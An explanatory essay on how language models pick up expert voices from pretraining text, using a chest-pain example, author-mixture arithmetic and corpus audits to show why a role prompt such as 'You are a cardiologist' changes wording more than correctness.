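# How Language Models Learn Expert Voices from Human Text, and What a Role Prompt Changes

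## What a language model learns from other people's writing

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. To produce writing, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

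The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network over a huge collection of documents (books, news, computer code, web forums) and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that came next in each document gets a higher probability. This task is called next-token prediction. It favours text that is likely to occur, including false sentences that many people write. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model.

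The next token in a document depends a good deal on who is writing, so predicting it takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins to set out the evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anybody believes this, but a model that continued with standard botany would predict badly, because the next sentence is likely to be one that a believer would write. Training therefore pushes the model to guess at the author even when the author isn't named, and the theory treats the whole collection of training text as a mixture of many authors' distributions.

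A base model makes an awkward assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes that its training does not cover taking turns or following instructions. If someone types in a medical question, the most likely continuation may be more questions of the kind found on similar web pages. Post-training addresses this by first teaching the model to imitate example dialogues and then adjusting it toward answers that people or other AI systems prefer, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The default assistant is the character that such a model presents when nobody has given it a role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) treats it as the main thing that post-training shapes, but the material for it seems to come from pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assistant as the nearest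 available blend of voices that happened to be in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues hold much the same view, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

Companies that build products on language models usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's first message. A role prompt, which many studies call a persona prompt, assigns the model an identity, such as "You are a cardiologist", and often appears in the system prompt. It only adds a few tokens to the front of the text, without changing the network's trained numbers or supplying medical facts. But Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains that the network's internal state at each position can draw on the states at all earlier positions, so the word "cardiologist" can affect every token of the answer. Computing probabilities based on earlier text in this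 way is called conditioning.

### One question, four kinds of writer

One of the questions for the cardiologist's role in the test set that Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built for *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* is whether someone should worry about chest pain that has lasted three days and gets worse on the stairs. It is a useful example because the answer matters and the medicine is fairly settled. Pain that comes on with effort can be angina, which means the heart is not getting enough blood. According to the NHS's *Angina* page, people who suspect they have it should see a doctor as soon as possible.

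Suppose that the same complaint turns up in four kinds of document. The continuations here are invented.

In a cardiology paper:

> Chest discomfort that comes on with exertion and eases with rest meets two of the three criteria for typical angina, so it is classified as atypical angina. Onset within the past three days warrants prompt evaluation. The pre-test probability of obstructive coronary disease depends on age, sex and symptom type.

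In a manual for clinic staff:

> Ask first whether the pain is there now. If it does not go away with rest, or the caller is sweaty, sick, light-headed or short of breath, dial 999 for them and stay on the line. If it comes and goes, put the call through to the duty doctor today. Do not suggest a cause.

On a patient forum:

> Had this exact thing last spring, only on stairs and hills. Told myself it was the new mattress lol. It was a blocked artery and I've got a stent now. Not a doctor, not trying to frighten you, but ring someone TODAY.

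In the transcript of a consultation, with only the doctor's words:

> Okay. And when you get to the top and stand still, does it ease off? How long does that take, would you say? Do you feel it anywhere else, in your arm or your jaw? Right. I'd like to get a tracing of your heart while you're here today, and then we'll go through it together.

Any of these could be a good prediction. The best one depends on the text before the complaint, such as a journal's title or a username and timestamp.

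The four passages belong to different registers. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, and say its features are common because they suit that situation. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly. The doctor's 56 words contain seven forms of "you" and three questions. The paper has neither, since its author is addressing nobody in particular. Researchers can also sort training text by register. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a classifier with separate classes for how-to instructions, for discussion forums, and for interviews and speeches, so it would probably put the manual, the forum post and the transcript in three different classes.

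Counts like these make up a stylistic signature, the measurable habits of vocabulary and grammar that distinguish the writing of a group or a person. A short script can measure a signature, and the person running it doesn't need to know any cardiology.

An archetype is the set of traits that a model associates with a kind of person. For example, the same cardiologist could write a paper and hold a consultation. The two texts would share almost no habits of wording, but both would reflect the same training, and in both the cardiologist would want to know how rest affects a patient's pain. Minder and colleagues similarly define a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, even if that speaker writes formally at work and casually to friends. An archetype extends this idea from one speaker to a type of person. No single document contains an archetype, so a model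 would have to assemble it from many. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

Norms are rules of conduct that a group's writing follows. The clinic manual consists almost entirely of them. Its first instruction, to find out whether the caller is in danger now, resembles real practice. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* reports that nurses who take calls for out-of-hours doctors in the Netherlands first check that the patient's circulation is stable, and that unstable vital signs trigger the highest level of urgency. Groups that sound nothing alike can also share a norm, such as the push for same-day action in the manual, the forum post and the doctor's advice.

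Norms and signatures can even conflict, as the word "atypical" in the cardiology paper shows. *Coronary computed tomographic angiography as gatekeeper for new-onset stable angina* describes a European scheme in which pain with two of three hallmarks (a constricting feeling, worsening with effort, relief with rest or nitroglycerin) counts as atypical angina, so the invented author has used the term correctly under that scheme. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021), a summary of that year's US chest-pain guideline, discourages the word as misleading. *Chest Pain Evaluation*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, explains that patients can take "atypical" to mean harmless. A model trained on decades of cardiology papers could therefore sound like a cardiologist while using a word that US guidance now discourages.

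### The signature without the knowledge

Changing five words in the passage from the cardiology paper would make it medically wrong, though it would still sound like a journal article. If "two" became "none", "atypical angina" became "noncardiac pain", and "warrants prompt" became "permits deferred", with the other 38 words unchanged, a reader who trusted the passage might stay at home with a failing heart. A model trained on next-token prediction could make such errors. It probably learns a profession's phrasing with much less training than it needs for the facts, because the phrasing recurs in nearly every document the profession produces, whereas a particular fact may appear in only a few.

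*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes small models, of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), that were trained further on ChatGPT's outputs. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own. But on tests of factual questions, coding and general knowledge with fixed right answers, the models trained on broad imitation data did no better than the starting models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner. One answer, about a machine learning technique, had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout. The models are old and weak by present standards, so the size of the gap between ratings and test scores is little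 guide to current systems. The lasting finding is that the two measures can disagree. Imitation could also teach knowledge when the data contained it. Training on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of one factual test raised the score on that test considerably.

In medicine the same gap can hurt people. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 patients' questions from an online health service and had a language model answer them. Four physicians judged 44% of those answers to be of low accuracy. When lay participants had to say whether an answer came from a doctor or a machine, they did about as well as guessing, and they felt confident whether they were right or wrong. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own. The comparison may explain some of this, because the doctors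 had typed short, sometimes ragged replies on a website, averaging 47 words, and a letter from a clinic might have been easier to tell apart. Still, the inaccurate answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' in length, emotional tone or ease of reading, so lay readers had few surface differences to go by.

### Sound, conduct, correctness

So the claim that a role prompt "makes the model answer like a cardiologist" combines three questions, and every study of the subject should address each of them. Did the answer's vocabulary and grammar move closer to those of cardiologists? Did the model's conduct change, so that it asked about pain at rest, admitted what it could not know and sent the urgent case to hospital? Were more of its statements and recommendations correct?

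The last two are easy to confuse because a cautious answer looks like a good one. A model that sent everyone with a minor pain to the emergency department would follow a norm of caution but give many of them the wrong advice. The American Heart Association's summary also says that patients at low risk do not routinely need urgent testing, and some participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were inclined to seek unnecessary care because of what they had read.

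A single overall score can hide how much an expert role changes a model's answers. Xiao and colleagues put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without expert roles, and had a second model grade the answers from one to five on six qualities. The average score was almost the same with no role (4.390) as with a fitting expert role chosen by a selection procedure (4.382). But the expert role raised expertise depth from 3.638 to 3.923 and lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.550, while accuracy, as in most such tests, was no higher.

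Wording alone, though, can change whether a model answers correctly. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) kept the medical facts of each question fixed and changed only the voice, from a clinical one to a patient's. Across 12 models, the error rate rose from 36.5% to 46.2%. This result does not show what a role prompt would do, because the voice was in the question rather than the answer, but it is a reason not to assume that voice has no effect on correctness without measuring it.

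### Which evidence can answer which question

Comparing word counts and grammatical measurements with those of real experts' texts can settle whether the sound changed. These measurements don't assess conduct or correctness, as the five-word sabotage of the cardiology paper shows. To assess conduct, somebody has to write down the norm and check answers against it, such as whether the reply told a person whose pain persists at rest to call an ambulance. Assessing correctness requires an answer key or a judge with the relevant knowledge. The crowd workers and lay participants in the studies above were poor judges of correctness, and a language model acting as judge should be treated with some suspicion too, since a fluent specialist manner may sway it as it sways people.

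A model's internal states can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions to detect whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Finding a correct medical fact, or a "cardiologist" pattern, in a model's internal states therefore would not show whether the model would give a patient the right answer.

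Surveys of training text show only what a model could have learned from. To show that a certain kind of writing caused a certain behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in their exposure to that writing. Minder and colleagues did this for conduct. They trained models on the same 500 billion tokens, inserting short reflections on values from the start of pretraining in some models and only near the end in others, then gave all of them identical post-training. The models with early insertions adhered more closely to the written principles. Myntti and colleagues trained separate small models on different registers and found large differences in test scores. However, they used only multiple-choice and similar benchmarks, which measure correctness, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model trained on forum text also learned to write like a forum user.

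## The theory: a mixture of authors, narrowed by context

Pretraining scores a model on every token. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. Suppose that 30 of every 100 documents with a certain opening continue with "dyspnoea", the medical word for breathlessness, and the other 70 with something else. Using natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.693 if the model gives "dyspnoea" a probability of 0.5, and 0.765 if it gives 0.1. The model minimizes its average loss by matching the frequency in the documents, which here means a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 0.611.

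Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, prove this in general, for any network design. The loss reaches its minimum only when, in every context that occurs, the model's probabilities equal those of the process that produced the training text. The excess over the minimum (0.082 for the model that guessed 0.5) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training therefore pushes the model toward the corpus's conditional distribution, which is how often each continuation follows each context.

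### Adding the authors

The text in a corpus comes from many types of author, and the letter z can stand for the type. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(text | context) = Σ p(z | context) × p(text | z, context), summed over all z.

In words, each type of author has its own probability of continuing in a given way. The overall probability is the average of these, weighted by how likely it is that each type is writing. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

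p(z | context) = p(z) × p(context | z) / p(context).

Here p(z) is type z's share of the corpus, and p(context | z) is how often that type writes that context. The denominator is the sum of p(z) × p(context | z) over all types, which makes the weights add up to one.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave an early version of this formula for language models, with a hidden "concept" behind each document instead of an author. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply the formula to speakers. Their z covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. These vary continuously, so they use an integral instead of a sum. They call a model that fits the formula a persona mixture model and argue that base models come close to being one.

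### A worked example

Suppose three groups write all the heart-related text in a corpus, and a role cue (a phrase that marks the writer as a cardiologist) appears before a question. The numbers here are invented.

| | Cardiologists | Patients | Journalists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the cue | 5% | 60% | 35% | 100% |
| Chance of writing the cue | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | |
| Share × chance | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
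| Share after the cue | 43% | 26% | 30% | 100% (rounded) |
| Chance of "dyspnoea" next | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | |

Without the cue, the probability of "dyspnoea" is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.03, or about 3.2%. With the new shares it is 14.2%, about four and a half times as high, although the cue contained no medical content. Cardiologists still make up less than half of the mixture because their starting share was so small.

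Now suppose that the question is already in specialist wording ("exertional chest discomfort, onset three days ago"), so that the shares before the cue are 80% cardiologists, 5% patients and 15% journalists. The probability of "dyspnoea" is then 24.5% before the cue. The same cue raises the cardiologists' share to about 98%, but it raises the probability of the word only to 29.4%. That probability cannot pass 30%, the cardiologists' own rate, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So a role prompt adds little when the question already reveals the setting, and it may add almost nothing to an exam question written in clinical prose.

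A few ordinary words can narrow the mixture quickly. If a question contains five words that are each twice as common in cardiologists' writing as in everybody else's, and the words occur independently within each group, they multiply the odds of a cardiologist author by 32. That raises the cardiologists' share of the mixture from 5% to 63% without a role prompt.

The same arithmetic applies to correctness. Suppose cardiologists state a certain fact correctly 95% of the time, and patients and journalists 85% of the time. The cue in the table raises the chance of a correct statement from 85.5% to 89.3%, but more than quadruples the chance of the word "dyspnoea". When groups differ more in vocabulary than in accuracy, the theory predicts that a role prompt will change an answer's wording much more than its correctness.

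These sums assume that the cue affects the text only through the type of author. A real model may also respond directly to the cue's words, for instance by repeating "cardiologist".

### How quickly context narrows the mixture

Riechers and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text from sources they had designed. In one experiment, half the sequences came from a source about Mr. Dursley and half from a source about Mr. Wonka, with filler such as "blah" and "something" between the names. Before either name had appeared, the trained network could not reliably predict which would follow "Mr." Once a name had appeared, the network predicted with high confidence that the same name would follow the next "Mr."

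In another experiment, each sequence recorded the flips of one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. No single flip rules out any coin, so the set of likely coins narrowed gradually. When the coin was fair, the predictions at first got worse, because the first few flips made a biased coin look likely. With a very large bag, the remaining excess loss halves each time the sequence doubles in length.

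Expert voices probably involve both kinds of evidence. A journal's standard headings, like Mr. Wonka's name, may be enough to rule out a patient as the writer. A habit of hedging is more like a coin's bias, since everyone hedges sometimes and only the rate differs. Several paragraphs of someone's writing can reveal such rates, but a four-word role prompt is too short to do so.

### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

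Andreas ran an experiment closer to human authorship than the coin example, with writers who disagree about the facts. In it, an encyclopedia committee has equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A single author writes each article by listing propositions he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and used them to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Nothing in the articles identified their authors.

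Of the trained network's new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, close to the committee's equal split among the three types. A linear classifier given the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial hidden state to the average for A-type articles, the output was A-type 89% of the time and O-type otherwise. So the network had learned to distinguish the author types without labels, and its internal representation of the type affected its output.

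This shows that such learning is possible, but the conditions were favourable. Andreas built the data from exactly three types of author, so a mixture was certain to fit. The 89% came from editing the network's state, a much more direct intervention than adding a sentence to the prompt. These authors also differed only in their beliefs, whereas cardiologists and patients differ in wording, purpose and knowledge.

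Andreas describes real writers using the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed. A person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention from the two, and acts on it. If the intention is to communicate, the act is an utterance. A cardiologist might believe that pain on the stairs could be angina, want the patient examined, decide to tell the patient so, and write "see a doctor today". The training text contains only the utterance, so a model that guesses at the author has to recover something that functions like the beliefs, desires and intention behind it.

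Andreas reviews several studies of real models that partly support this. In one, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. By setting that unit's value by hand, they could control whether the new reviews the network wrote were positive.

A study by Lin and colleagues is closer to role prompting. They collected questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model with a standard prompt answered about 38% of them truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to under 20%. The theory predicts a gain in correctness here because careful and careless authors answer such questions so differently. But besides naming the professor, the prompt included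 truthful answers to unrelated questions and described the professor's wish to be accurate, and the model still got 42% wrong. Results like these motivated the hypothesis that models learn a general "truthful persona".

### Simulators and role play

*Simulators*, one of the best-known accounts of language models, expresses the same idea without the algebra. Its pseudonymous writer, janus (2022), compares a trained model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student who fails an exam, but the failure is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and attributes knowledge and goals to the characters. On this view, a bad answer from one character is weak evidence about what the model could write as another.

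Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play that draws on "a vast repertoire of archetypes" from novels, biographies, interview transcripts and the rest of the training text. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. In their example, a game of 20 questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the other player regenerates the chatbot's final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues call the set of characters still compatible with the conversation a superposition, which is p(z | context) in the formula.

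The prompt "You are a cardiologist" therefore selects many possible cardiologists, some brisk, some cautious, and some trained decades ago. Kang and colleagues argue that any short list of traits likewise selects many different people. Two runs from the same description can work correctly and still produce people who contradict each other, because both fit the description. Long life stories or samples of one person's conversation narrow the possibilities much further.

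### What the formula leaves open

Almost any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, so the formula alone doesn't show what happens inside a network. It holds just as well when z is whether a document has an odd or even number of words as when z separates cardiologists from patients. It would also hold for a huge lookup table that stored the frequency of every continuation and represented no authors. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents its characters explicitly.

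Author types have an advantage over odd and even word counts because, as Minder and colleagues point out, inferring a consistent speaker helps with prediction. A lookup table is also unrealistic, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Riechers and colleagues note that a predictor with limited memory has to group contexts that lead to the same future, and grouping by author would be a natural way to do some of this. These are good reasons to expect a network to keep track of authors, but they are not observations of a network doing it.

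The observations come mostly from small artificial cases such as the encyclopedia and the coins. The coin experiments tested the formula, because the networks' losses could have differed from the curves that the researchers had calculated from theory, but they matched. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "latent posterior model" for the claim that a network keeps a running probability for each hidden source and weights the sources' predictions by those probabilities. The paper describes this model as a good approximation in synthetic settings, such as when a network has to work out a linear relationship from example points. For large language models, the claim needs support from measurements of internal patterns that correspond to roles.

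Much of the theory's practical use doesn't depend on how that turns out. In the worked example, a role mattered less when the question was more specialised, and it could not make a word more frequent than it is in the selected authors' writing. Researchers can test both predictions from the model's output alone.

### Who writes "You are a cardiologist"?

The table gave cardiologists a 0.20 chance of writing the role cue. That might be reasonable for a job title under a signature, but it seems too high for the sentence "You are a cardiologist", which real cardiologists seldom have a reason to write. The people who write it probably include exam setters, role-playing gamers and novelists who write in the second person. The sentence may therefore select people who portray cardiologists.

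The effect could be large. Suppose that such portrayers write 1% of the heart-related text, with journalists down to 34%, and that they write the sentence with probability 0.01, against 0.0001 for everyone else. After the sentence, the portrayers' share is about 50%, and the cardiologists' share has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. If portrayers overuse jargon and write "dyspnoea" with probability 0.40, the word's probability rises from 3.5% to 21.7%, higher than the 14.2% in the original example. The output would then sound more like cardiology even though cardiologists' writing had less influence on it.

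Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, makes a similar argument about praise. Describing a character as clever should improve the answers only if characters described that way tend to be right in actual internet text. A character with an IQ of 9,000 almost certainly belongs to fiction, and bad fiction has many geniuses who make mistakes when the plot requires it. Adding a line that says the story is completely true doesn't solve the problem, because that line may be part of the fiction too. Nardo argues from the theory and gives no measurements.

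Xie and colleagues offer a partial reply, because the prompts they studied were unnatural too. Their example lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Even so, they prove that a model which fits its training distribution exactly will settle on the right concept, θ*, as the examples accumulate, provided that for every rival concept θ

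Σ KL(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter).

The left side adds up, token by token, how much worse the rival predicts an example than the true concept does. The right side is the error from the unnatural openings and joins. If the left side is larger, the true concept's advantage grows with each further example. In experiments on a small synthetic dataset, accuracy rose as the examples became longer and more numerous, which is consistent with this. But a role prompt is one short sentence, so no such advantage accumulates. The theorem therefore supports showing a model several passages of a cardiologist's writing more than it supports telling the model that it is a cardiologist.

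*Simulators* gives a different reply, which is that most prompts that produce coherent text never occur in the training data and work because words combine in systematic ways. A network that has learned how "you are" and "cardiologist" behave in thousands of other sentences may handle the combination sensibly. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the derivation, because the corpus has no frequencies to match for a context it doesn't contain. The essay itself raises the worry that many different rules could fit the training text equally well but give different predictions on other text.

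For the assistants people use, post-training may matter more than either reply. If the example dialogues pair role instructions with suitable answers, such an instruction becomes an ordinary way for an expert's text to begin. Marks and colleagues extend the theory to post-trained models with their persona selection model, which describes the assistant as one of the characters the language model has learned to simulate.

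### Finite training and text without a single author

The derivation also assumes training reaches the minimum. According to Baker and colleagues, reaching it would take infinite data, infinite capacity and perfect optimisation, and real networks only approximate the result. Andreas writes that learning hidden variables without labels is difficult and often converges on the wrong values. A model may therefore merge similar types of author or miss rare ones.

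Kang and colleagues measured how well base models approximate ordinary speakers. They had the models continue conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chatbot logs, and compared the results with what the human participants had written. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, where a score near 1 means that two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. These scores are impressive, but they describe whole populations. A model could match Reddit users in general and still do badly with a type of author who writes a tiny fraction of the text.

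The same researchers report that models struggle to "unknow" things, which the mixture formula would not predict. In a true mixture, a simulated patient would have a patient's ignorance, yet base models usually make typical human errors less often than people do. Facts learned from one group's writing seem to carry over into the voices of others. If so, a model answering in its default voice may already have access to much of what cardiologists wrote, and a role prompt would make less new knowledge available.

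Finally, some text has no single author. Committees write guidelines, a consultation transcript has two speakers, and programs generate logs. Andreas concedes that the belief-desire-intention account leaves out text with no communicative purpose. The obvious remedy is to let z stand for any process that produces documents. Xie and colleagues' "concept" can be a format, such as the short encyclopedia biography, and *Simulators* allows for simulated things that have no goals. This works well enough for a guideline, since a committee of cardiologists may write in a more uniform voice than any of its members. But widening z brings back the problem with odd and even word counts, because a category that can be anything can't be used to predict anything. The theory is most useful when z is something researchers can name and count in advance, such as articles in cardiology journals or posts on patient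 forums. The size of those categories depends on what developers put into the corpus.

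## What kinds of expert writing the training text contains

The worked example assumed that cardiologists wrote 5% of the heart-related text. Nobody can look up the true figure, because most web pages have no reliable record of who wrote them. Researchers who audit training text mostly sort it by type of document instead, which gives indirect evidence about who wrote it.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) audited 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text for openly documented models. They assigned each page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained small classifiers on those labels to categorize the whole corpus.

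Measured in tokens, academic writing made up 2.7% of the corpus, tutorials 3.6%, audio transcripts 2.5%, Q&A forums 0.8% and documentation 0.6%. Together these five make up 10.2%, less than product pages (11.5%) and less than half the share of personal blogs (22.9%). The share of expert writing also seems small when counting pages instead of tokens. In *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026), a small dataset of 1,111 web pages, lists and landing pages make up more than half.

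Some formats are narrower or broader than their names suggest. "Documentation" mostly means writing for software developers, so the invented clinic manual would not fit there easily. "Q&A forum" covers sites with a question-and-answer layout, such as Stack Exchange, while a patient forum would probably count as a comment section (8.3%). "Audio transcript" includes newspaper interviews, court hearings, podcasts, lectures and films, so some of the doctors in it are played by actors. The format classifier's labels also differed from the large model's on about 8% of the pages where the large model was confident, so a share as small as 0.6% is a rough estimate.

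### The same subject in many formats

Wettig and colleagues measured how much a page's topic reveals about its format. They used normalized mutual information,

NMI = 2 × I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F)),

where H is the entropy of a label (how unpredictable it is) and I is the amount by which knowing the topic T reduces the uncertainty about the format F. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It came to about 0.10, so knowing that a page is about health does little to show whether it is a paper, a blog or a forum thread.

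Health pages make up 6.5% of the corpus. If topic and format were independent, academic writing about health would be 6.5% × 2.7%, or 0.18% of the corpus, which is about 350 million tokens. Comment sections about health would have about 1.1 billion tokens and health blogs about 3 billion. The real figure for academic health writing is probably higher, because some topics and formats can be closely linked even when the overall score is low, as documentation is with software development. Still, most of the web text about medicine that a model trains on is not from papers.

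This near-independence of topic and format should help a model learn voices. Patients, bloggers and researchers all write about angina, and researchers also write about soil and tax law, so a model has to track both subject and manner to predict well. If only researchers wrote about angina, it could treat the two as one thing and still predict well. Automatic grouping tends to miss this distinction. When Wettig and colleagues clustered documents by similarity of content, the clusters matched topics (0.46) much better than formats (0.13). A developer who uses such clusters to balance a corpus therefore balances subjects more than voices.

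### What a model learns from one register

Myntti and colleagues counted tokens by register in another English web corpus, HPLT v2. They found 314 billion tokens of discussion forums, 100 billion of how-to instructions and 32 billion of spoken language such as interviews and speeches. Informational description (wikis and information sites) had 695 billion. These figures can't be added up because one document may carry several labels. For example, about 70 billion tokens count as both how-to and informational.

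The researchers then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, using the same design and up to 100 billion tokens for each, and tested all the models on nine benchmarks. A model trained on a random sample of the whole corpus averaged 45.7%. Among the single-register models, the averages were 44.7% for how-to instructions, 43.7% for informational description, 43.1% for discussion forums, 42.2% for spoken language and 35.8% for song lyrics.

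The models' strengths differed widely, which the averages hide. The how-to model beat nearly all the others at reasoning about physical objects and at completing sentences, but it was among the worst on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. The model trained on informational description led on MMLU and on science exams and was mediocre or poor elsewhere. Narrative text (news and blogs) helped with questions about social situations, but the model trained on it barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. The model trained on opinion writing, which includes reviews and sermons, did surprisingly well, especially on social situations and common sense. The spoken-language model was weak overall but did relatively well on common-sense questions.

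Registers differ in the knowledge they contain as well as in style. People who write instructions explain how things behave when someone pushes, heats or cuts them, but seldom mention who won an election. This makes it more plausible that changing a model's voice could change whether its answers are correct. It isn't direct evidence, because a model can use facts it learned from one voice when it writes in another.

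Mixtures did better than nearly all the single registers. The best one combined how-to text, descriptions, opinion and the how-to/informational hybrid, and it averaged 47.5%. Adding narrative text lowered the average to 47.2%, and adding discussion forums as well lowered it to 46.4%. This doesn't show that forum text is harmful, because each addition left less room for the other registers, and with one model per mixture, a one-point difference could be partly luck. The hybrid was the only single category to beat the full corpus, at 46.5%. A clinical manual would probably belong in that category, since it explains a condition and tells readers what to do about it.

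These benchmarks don't measure whether a model asks a worried person the right next question, and the choice of benchmark can affect what the corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of text and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given test. For MMLU, the predicted mixture raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8% and cut audio transcripts from 2.5% to 0.2%, so a developer who optimised only for exam questions would remove almost all the recorded speech. For HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, it raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%.

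### How quality filters change the mix

Most developers choose documents with a quality filter, a small classifier that scores each document, and keep the highest-scoring ones rather than setting the proportions by hand. Wettig and colleagues studied two well-known filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. The DCLM filter gives high scores to text that resembles a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations written by GPT-4, with some answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Neither filter takes format as an input, but both change the mix of formats considerably.

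| Share of tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Two models trained on "the web" can start from very different mixtures of voices, depending on how the text was filtered. Before filtering, the text has about three tokens from comment sections for every token of academic writing. FineWeb-Edu reverses the balance, leaving more than two tokens of academic writing for every token from comment sections. In the mixture formula, this changes p(z), the starting share of each type of author, and shifts the odds between these two types by a factor of nearly seven. DCLM barely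 changes those odds, but it doubles the share of transcripts and triples that of Q&A forums.

Wettig and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats. They copied the filtered corpus's proportions but picked documents at random within each combination of topic and format. The FineWeb-Edu filter had raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score from 51.6% to 54.2%. Random documents in the same proportions gave 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. Matching the formats alone kept 33% of the gain, so the topics mattered too. For the DCLM filter, matching both topics and formats kept 35% of the gain, which suggests that this filter works mainly by choosing particular documents within each combination.

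It would be natural to assume that the DCLM filter leaves a corpus that reads like a chatbot. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give reasons to doubt this. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document x the score

s(x) = p(x | reference) / (p(x | reference) + p(x | web)).

This is Bayes' rule for two equally common sources. A document can score well without being typical of the reference collection if it is much less typical of the web at large. In the experiments, stricter filtering generally improved test scores, but it improved the models' predictions of the reference text only up to a point, after which they got worse. The same happened with the two reference sets behind DCLM. The filter seems to work more by discarding what is typical of bad web pages than by collecting text like GPT-4's.

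A document's style can still decide whether it gets into the training text. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents as Wikipedia-style prose without changing the information. All three filters they tested gave the new versions higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, with increases in all 26 subject areas. Depending on the filter, 5% to just over 7% of the documents went from failing the usual threshold to passing it. Some of the rise may be deserved, since rewriting can also remove clutter. But the result suggests that a patient's accurate account of angina is more likely to get into the training text if it is written like an encyclopedia article.

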